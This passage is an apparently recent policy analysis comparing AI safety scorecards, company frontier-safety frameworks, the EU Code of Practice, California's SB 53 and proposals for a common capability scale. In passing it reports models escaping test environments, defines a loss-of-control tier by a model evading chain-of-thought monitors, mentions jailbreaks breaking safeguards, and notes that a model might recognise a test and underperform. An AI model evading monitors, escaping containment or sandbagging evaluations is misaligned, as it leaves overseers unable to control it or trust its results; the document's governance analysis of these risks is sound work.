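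AISI's simulated network attack comes closer to what a capability label describes, but AISI doesn't convert the results into a grade or say which company's threshold a model would cross.

### Objections to the scorecards

Mistral, which came last in the index, told AFP that the institute's criteria don't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral many times and it never answered the survey. Because people can download Mistral's models, its objection has some force for indicators such as protecting safeguards from further training. It has much less force for the framework domain, because a developer of open models can write down its thresholds as easily as any other developer, and Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework.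 Stelling and colleagues note that it hadn't done so.

Critics can also question the weights. In the study of twelve frameworks, OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identifying risks (32 percent to 26) and on deciding which are acceptable (28 to 21). Anthropic scores slightly higher on reducing risks (41 to 38) and much higher on governance (49 to 35). If governance counted for less than about 19 percent instead of 25, with the other three groups sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. There is no evidence that 25 percent is a better weight than 18.

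Individual scores involve judgement too. OpenAI and xAI both get 50 percent for their commitments to halt development, although OpenAI says it will halt at its Critical threshold and xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score some passages differently, so they publish the weights, and the reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores. Anyone who disagrees can change a number and recalculate the ranking.

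The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and sets no weights within a domain, so readers of the index can't reconstruct how a company's grade was reached. The institute says that leaving the weights open lets experts stress what they consider most important, but concedes that it makes the grading less consistent. Seven experts may well notice things that a checklist would miss. But when two companies are a few hundredths of a point apart, as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are, their order could depend on who graded which domain.

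A single overall grade also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Raising either domain by a full point would add the same 0.17 to the overall score, although better disclosure and a credible control plan are hardly equal achievements. The institute publishes the domain grades, which largely answers this objection for readers who look beyond the overall grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the index to judge how well a vendor is governed, not to rank products.

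The most serious complaint is that scorecards reward companies for what they write down, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes well-written documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are true. It tries to fill the gaps with its survey, but four of the nine companies didn't respond.

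Disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests relate to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks earlier. Its competitors may have done the same or worse, but they disclosed less for the reviewers to criticise.

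Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to publish the practices on their list, so a framework that omits them deserves a low score whatever the company does in private. That is a fair way to judge a public commitment, but it doesn't help with companies that break their commitments. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share test results. An audit with access to internal records, which some laws have begun to require, could catch broken commitments that outsiders can't see.

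The study also scores whether a company has a threshold and how clearly the company describes it, but not whether the threshold is set at the right level. A company could score well with a threshold so high that a model becomes dangerous long before reaching it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them in July 2025. The final framework, published the following month, omitted these thresholds.

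## What have laws made formal so far?

Laws in the European Union and California require the largest AI developers to set thresholds and follow them, but each developer still decides where its thresholds lie. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring its own framework, even though it alone defines the labels in that framework.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers specific to such models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the requirement currently applies to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET finds the Act vague about what companies must do. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details.

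The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list, so if the Act covers their models, they have to show compliance another way.

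The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also justify its criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin.

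A signatory to the Code may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. This rule is firmer than any Anthropic's own policy now contains. But Anthropic still sets the criteria, so the Code would require it to stop only if it judged its own model too dangerous.

Tiers can also be "measurable" without being comparable. One company could set a tier at 10 percent on a cyber test and another at 90 percent on a different test, and both tiers would be measurable. The Code sets no scores, and it lets companies express their estimate of the harm as a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical".

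The EU's code of practice is more specific about security and reporting. Signatories must plan for attackers including a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. OpenAI's High security standard names no attacker. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the public reports they checked. The AI Office can therefore compare companies in much more detail than the public can.

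The Code also limits how far a company can control outside evaluators who test a model after release. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

One clause in the Code depends on comparing two models directly. If a company can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, it can skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access after release. The reference model must have come out before the Code did, or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable.

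The new model has to pass three checks. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially add to the risk. And it must have no known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it materially riskier.

The clause mostly helps a company compare its own models. A company needs enough information about the reference model to assess it fully, including access to its weights, and it will seldom have that for a rival's model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If it can show that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the two smaller models, it has little left to do for them.

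In this comparison, saturated benchmarks could hide a real difference between the two models. The Code reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide enough safety margin. It also seems to prevent a long chain of small increases, because a model that skipped part of the assessment can't serve as the reference for the next one.

The Code's security rules do require a comparison between companies. A model is exempt from these rules if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. But the Code doesn't specify a test for this, so two companies could reach different answers about similar models.

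### What the Commission can enforce

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. Some questions concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

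### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows these thresholds to have several tiers but doesn't prescribe any tiers.

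California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe using the same thresholds as New York's RAISE Act, according to Anterola and colleagues: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident to which the model materially contributes. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

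These conditions make the definition narrower than the figures alone would. Suppose AI helps criminals commit 400,000 extra frauds a year, each costing the victim $500,000. The losses would total $200 billion, which is on the scale of what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe harm. But the frauds wouldn't count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because no single one comes close to $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues similarly caution against equating annual estimates of cybercrime losses with the legal figure.

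A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a framework, breaks its own framework, doesn't report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Building or releasing a model that crosses a threshold is not in itself a violation. The law requires a company to describe how it will mitigate catastrophic risks and then do so, which Anterola and colleagues describe more loosely as a requirement to mitigate those risks.

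This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises to stop when a model scores above 20 percent on a named test, a prosecutor can easily prove that it broke the promise. That is much harder if the company promised "appropriate" measures for "significant" risks. Publication gives companies some reason to be precise, because researchers can criticise vague frameworks and rank them lower.

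### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets developers set the thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. Audits could catch a company that breaks its own rules, but two companies with different rules could both pass without their labels being comparable. A registry can help a company or regulator find an auditor, but it doesn't specify what the auditor should measure.

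The US executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark of cyber ability. This benchmark comes closest of all these measures to a common test, since the government could run it on several companies' models. People outside the government would learn little from it unless officials published at least a summary of the results.

| Measure | What it adds | Common capability threshold? | Common test? |
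|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Measurable tiers for four named risks | No, each company sets its own | No, only standards for good testing |
| California SB 53 | A published framework that the company must follow | No, only a shared definition of catastrophe | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties from 2027 | No, only a shared definition of catastrophe | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | No | No |
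| California's auditor registry | A list of auditors | No | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | A classified cyber benchmark | None made public | Partly, for cyber only |

The state laws face federal opposition. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation. In September 2026, he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "robust internal controls".

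### OpenAI's two yardsticks

OpenAI has one document for its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, and another for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The second is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
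|---|---|---|
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Dangers with levels | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber, loss of control |
| Models covered | Models in development and on release | Released models, and some used internally |

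Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical in cyber and biology. Tier 3 in cyber has the same wording as Critical. Tier 2 differs mainly in requiring that the model provide substantial uplift to "small organizations", whereas High doesn't name an attacker. A model useful only to a large state hacking agency might therefore be High without reaching tier 2.

Tier 1 covers weaker models, which have had no label under the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. But the tier isn't very informative. In cyber, for example, it includes both a model that repeats public information and one that gives material technical help with an attack in progress.

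The tiers for loss of control have no close equivalent in the older document. To reach tier 2, a model must work about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and be able to evade detection reliably, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. A model could speed up OpenAI's research enough to be rated High in self-improvement without evading detection reliably enough for tier 2. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

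The two definitions of severe harm matter more to a reader than the different names. An attack that kills 300 people counts as severe in the document for regulators but is too small to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI finds under the Preparedness Framework that it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, that finding doesn't necessarily cover such an attack.

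The legal document also leaves out the serious injuries that California's SB 53 counts alongside deaths, because OpenAI's figure covers only "fatalities". An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would qualify under the law but not under OpenAI's figure. OpenAI lists the figure as one example of severe harm, so it could still treat the attack as severe.

OpenAI's two documents use nearly the same capability levels, which is odd because they define harm so differently. If OpenAI had based the levels on the number of deaths a model could cause, we would expect a lower threshold for 50 deaths than for thousands. One explanation is that the levels mark natural steps in ability. A novice who can make a known pathogen might kill ten people or ten thousand, so the same threshold could make sense for both definitions. In that case, we can learn little from the death toll in either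 document about how OpenAI chose the threshold.

The choice of document may also affect which promises are enforceable. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk, but it includes no equivalent rule to halt development at tier 3. California might therefore find it harder to penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking the promise to halt, though it could still argue that the company had misled the public.

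### How Anthropic and Google fit the same rules

Anthropic also separates its legal duties from its own policy. Its best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, now has no tiers for cyber offence, but the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for SB 53 in December 2025 includes them. As a signatory of the EU Code, Anthropic must also have cyber tiers.

Google has less need for a second set of levels because its Frontier Safety Framework already covers the four risks named in the Code, although its level for manipulation is exploratory. Google may find it harder to show that its levels are measurable, because its cyber level has no figure for severe harm.

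The public summary of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. The Code lets companies use other criteria in place of tiers, but only for risks outside the four it names, and harmful manipulation is one of those four. The framework therefore seems to fall short of the Code on this point, unless the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office contains these tiers.

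OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but defines them with phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and "reasonably hardened targets". The document doesn't include the indicative test scores for each tier, so readers can't check whether the tiers are measurable, though a regulator with the scores could.

### Has any regulator rejected a company's tiers?

As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have ruled that a company's tiers are inadequate. The Commission has so far asked questions, mostly about incidents and safeguards. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), in November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped from their test environments, while it was still analysing the answers to its first requests. Both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission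 had learned of some cases from the press.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the new questions, which include how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. It also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check test results and computing use. Without it, the Commission might not notice that a company had put a model in the wrong tier, though it could tell if a tier was badly worded.

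California has also sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and wrongly assured the public that it tested them under strict control. The caption cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

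These are allegations, and they mainly concern how OpenAI contained its models and what it told the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the attorney general calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. California could prove that OpenAI failed to control its models without a court deciding whether OpenAI had set the High and Critical tiers at the right levels.

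Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted it, OpenAI would have to accept outside oversight that neither its own framework nor SB 53 requires.

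## What would a common scale require?

Several other industries use safety levels that are shared across companies. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have biosafety levels, makers of emergency shutdown systems have safety integrity levels, and sellers of security products have Common Criteria assurance levels. Each of these scales has parts that a common AI scale would also need, though none would transfer directly to AI.

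### Levels in other industries

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health define four biosafety levels in their manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Each level is a set of working practices, equipment and building features. A laboratory chooses a level by assessing the microbe and the planned work, so the same microbe may need a higher level for a procedure that sprays droplets into the air. At level 3, staff check that the building works as designed before it opens and at least once a year afterwards. No single body certifies every laboratory, but a federal programme registers and inspects those that hold the most dangerous agents.

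Safety integrity levels (SILs) are closer to a measurement. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, defines each level as a range of failure rates. It uses one set of ranges for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that act often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
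|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor gets dangerously high once in 10 years, and the plant can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, so it has to meet SIL 3. The required level follows from the danger and from how much risk people will accept.

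These ranges work because engineers can estimate how often a valve or sensor breaks. Software design faults don't occur at random in the same way, so IEC 61508 addresses them by prescribing development methods that get stricter at each level. AI safeguards have the further problem that attackers search for inputs that make them fail. A filter that misses 1 in 10,000 ordinary dangerous requests might miss every request written with a new jailbreak.

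The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. They have seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, which describe how thoroughly evaluators checked a product's security claims. A product with modest claims can therefore have a higher level than a more secure product that was checked less thoroughly. To make products comparable, buyers and governments also write "protection profiles", which are shared lists of security requirements for one type of product.

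| Scale | Who defines the levels | How testing works | Who certifies | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels (US) | Two federal health agencies | Risk assessment and checks of the facility | No single body; federal inspection for some agents | The laboratory checks the facility again after significant changes |
| Safety integrity levels | An international standards body | Failure-rate calculations and review of the design process | Independent assessors, with private certificates available | Engineers analyse the effects and repeat the affected steps |
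| Common Criteria | A group of governments, through an international standard | Licensed laboratories check documents, designs and products | National certification bodies | The certificate covers one version; a major change needs a new evaluation |

AI already has some of these parts. Outside institutes test some models, and the EU Code describes what good testing involves. But no outside body has defined capability levels for all developers, nobody certifies which level a model belongs to, and no shared rule determines which changes require a new test. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them. Under a system like the Common Criteria, a certificate for the version AISI tested would not automatically have covered the version OpenAI launched.

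AI also lacks an agreed quantity to measure, such as the failure rates that IEC 61508 uses. Jackson and colleagues found no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risk. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

### Putting a price on cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues propose common floors, which are minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them that any company may make stricter. For cyberattacks, they calculate expected harm from attempts, success rate and damage, then multiply it by an exposure factor based on how the developer releases the model. The exposure factor is 1 for public access through an interface.

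They divide cybercrime into ten types and estimate how many extra attacks a model as capable as Mythos Preview would enable in a year. The table combines the four most sophisticated types.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
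| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four most sophisticated types | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
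| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent (1 / 67.9) of its level under public access. Blocking 95 percent of the harm wouldn't be enough, because the remaining 5 percent would come to $3.4 billion.

| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
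| Public interface | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | About 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | About 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to zero | Less than $0.01 billion |

Only two of the inputs come from outside evidence. One is the estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. The other is the 60 percent success rate against large firms, which is Mythos Preview's score on AISI's simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues chose the rest, including the number of extra attempts, the other success rates and all the exposure factors. They also adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion.

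The $500 billion estimate could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, and the added harm scales with it. The permitted exposure therefore ranges from about 7 percent at the low estimate to 0.7 percent at the high one. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two sceptics of AI doom forecasts urge readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking estimates of catastrophe. Readers can do that here because Anterola and colleagues publish every number, and they call their result a first pass.

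Their firmest conclusion is that the harm from public access to such a model would exceed the $1 billion limit. They test this by supposing that defenders also use AI. If that cancelled all the harm from the first four types of attack, about $18 billion would remain. But most of that depends on treating a 60 percent score on a network without active defenders as the success rate against real companies. Their own step-by-step estimate of that rate is 8.4 percent. With that figure and no harm from the first four types, the total falls to about $2.8 billion, or $0.55 billion at the low end of the cybercrime estimate. The total stays above $1 billion under any one of these three changes, but not under all three together.

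The calculation also doesn't show how capable a model has to be before it needs extra safeguards. If the model never completed AISI's attack, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because Anterola and colleagues leave the less skilled crimes unchanged. By this measure, public access to a model much weaker at hacking would also be unacceptable.

The ten types of attack can also depend on each other. A password stolen by phishing may let an attacker into a large firm, but the model just adds the two kinds of harm. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which link such events and make the probability of each depend on the others. Better data on how often phishing succeeds would then change the estimate for later break-ins. The method still needs good data, but it makes the links between the assumptions explicit.

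### One success in ten runs

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks on AISI's network is distinguishable from zero. This floor doesn't rely on the dollar figures. Testers would fix in advance the number of runs, the test harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. The model would cross the floor if the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact interval used earlier for these scores, was above zero.

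Requiring the lower end of a 95 percent interval to be above zero is the same as requiring at least one success, so the rule still lets one noisy result decide the matter, which it was meant to prevent. For one success in *n* runs, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*), which is about 0.003 for ten runs and above zero for any number of runs.

A rule that guards against a lucky run has to set a minimum rate above zero. If the lower end of the interval must exceed 5 percent, the model would need 3 successes in 10 runs, or 7 in 50.

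| Rule | Successes needed | Chance of crossing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end above zero, 10 runs | 1 | 9.6% | 40% | 89% |
| Lower end above 5%, 10 runs | 3 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 32% |
| Lower end above 5%, 50 runs | 7 | Less than 0.01% | 1.2% | 90% |

The stricter rule with only ten runs misses about two thirds of models that succeed 20 percent of the time. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 would have crossed the floor with AISI's score of 3 but not with the scores of 1 and 2 that OpenAI reported. With 50 runs, the rule flags a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time as reliably as the original rule does, and it almost never flags one that succeeds 1 percent of the time. Fifty runs would use up to 5 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost up to $50,000, which is trivial for a leading developer.

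There is still a good argument for taking one success seriously. A model can't complete 32 steps of an attack unless it has some ability to do so, and an attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. After a single success, a developer could therefore apply temporary safeguards, run the test 50 more times, and base the label on the new runs.

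The proposal also includes two higher floors, one for finding software flaws without human help and one for breaking into well-defended systems. These matter more now that several models have completed AISI's attack. Anterola and colleagues cite research reporting that a system called TitanCA found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They think this passes the floor for finding flaws, at least in open-source software, but not the one for break-ins.

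### Why there is no biological floor

Anterola and colleagues try the same method on biological weapons and conclude that they can't yet set a floor. In cybersecurity, they can compare their estimates with crime reports and test results. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm a typical one does. Experts can estimate these numbers but can't check them against past attacks.

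One method divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each one. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of getting the planning right, a 10 percent chance of obtaining what is needed, a 2 percent chance of preparing it and a 10 percent chance of delivering it. The chance of success across these four stages is 1 in 10,000. Perfect planning advice can only double this, to 1 in 5,000. Raising the chance of successful preparation from 2 to 20 percent would make it 1 in 1,000.

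Developers mostly test planning and laboratory knowledge, where models already do well. On the Virology Capabilities Test, leading models score about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent. But there are no agreed AI tests for the preparation and delivery stages, which also depend on physical work and hands-on skill.

Trials that cover most of the process have given unclear results. In Anthropic's trials with experts, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Reviewers judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance.

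Multiplying the probabilities of completing each stage can also make an attack look harder than it is. If there are two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of success, someone who can try both has a 19 percent chance of completing it. Laboratory robots and automated DNA synthesis could weaken the physical barriers.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe how a floor would work once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with uncertainty ranges, and a computer would combine the estimates in thousands of simulated scenarios. The floor would apply if the model's help exceeded a preset level, such as doubling the chance of success, and came mainly from the physical stages. The companies' similar wording for known weapons wouldn't be enough for a common floor, because Anthropic has said its own wording is too vague to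 judge confidently whether a model passes.

### A speed limit for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead of harm. A company would cross their floor if a model sped up the company's progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The pace is the rise in the score from one leading model to a later one, divided by the time between them.

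They chose this floor to fit all three companies' thresholds. At five times the normal pace, a company makes 15 months of progress in 3 months and ends up a year ahead of the trend. At Anthropic's doubled pace, it makes 24 months of progress in 12 months and also ends up a year ahead. Google's "substantially" is vague enough to fit either pace.

But the two tests give different results for speeds in between. A company that moved at three times the normal pace for a year would gain two years on the trend without ever crossing the floor. A rule based on total gain could avoid this by applying the floor whenever a company gains a year on the trend within any 12 months, whether it goes twice as fast as normal for all 12 or five times as fast for three.

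The paper's example falls in this gap. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. Anthropic's progress over that period was 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier baseline of 16.4. This is well below five times, but above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. That threshold also requires automated research to be a plausible cause.

The result is sensitive to dates. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 60 days later with the same score, its measured pace would have been only 1.8 times the baseline. An auditor would need to know when each model finished training, which companies don't always publish. The baseline is just the slope between two older Claude models, and Anthropic calculated the scores with its own selection of benchmarks. Companies would all need to use the same version of the index before anyone could compare them this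 way.

A faster pace may also come from buying more chips rather than from automating research. Anterola and colleagues argue that the distinction doesn't matter much for safety, since faster progress brings the other dangers sooner whatever its cause.

### Proposals from late 2026

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate committee responsible for technology, published a plan on October 7, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. The dangers would include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, and agents that escape from test environments. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met the standards before it released a model. The plan would give AI a common standard, an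 outside body to write it and an independent check before use, all of which the older scales have and AI lacks. NIST would have the difficult job of deciding what to measure and where to set any levels.

OpenAI's proposal of November 30 is more specific about measurement. OpenAI wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published eight days earlier.

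To calculate perplexity, testers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. Suppose the probabilities for three tokens are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

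Perplexity gives a continuous score, needs no human grader and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a set of exam questions. But two models that predict a text equally well can have different perplexities if they divide it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models give a whole text the same probability. If one divides it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, the other, which divides it into 200, has a perplexity of 4. Testers can correct for this by averaging the log-probability over characters instead of tokens. They would also have to use the same text for every model and keep it out of the training data.

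Even a corrected perplexity score wouldn't measure danger directly. Better tools and further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A model that predicts text very well may also contain little information about viruses if its developer removed that material from its training data. Perplexity could trigger closer testing, much as the amount of computing power does in the EU's AI Act, but it couldn't replace the levels for cyber or biological ability.

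In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI development from turning into full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. It would slow work on the most advanced models more generally. Amodei does not propose a scale, but a legal speed limit would need a shared measure of speed. The index that Anterola and colleagues use is one candidate.

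Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This resembles a common floor, except that governments, not companies, may go further.

The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale that several companies could share, though it rates jailbreaks, not models. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, for how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets 0 for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, so the baseline moves as AI improves, and a 0 in 2028 may cover much more dangerous help than a 0 in 2026. The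 forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. If companies adopt it, they will also need to explain how its "critical" rating differs from other uses of the word.

### Objections to a common scale

**Developers would train for the test.** Once a label depends on a specific test, a company can train its model on similar tasks or adjust it until it scores just below the limit. A model might also recognise the test and underperform. These problems already affect companies' own tests, but a single shared test would make them worse because every developer would have the same target.

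An outside institute could reduce the problem by keeping its tasks secret and replacing them regularly, with enough old tasks in each new set to link the scores. It could also report two results for each model. The first would use a fixed harness and budget so that models could be compared. The second would come from the institute's best effort to draw out the model's ability, and would be harder to compare but closer to what an attacker might achieve.

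Written assessments are probably easier to manipulate than secret tests. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would struggle to game, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could game one too, citing Anthropic's separate framework for California's law.

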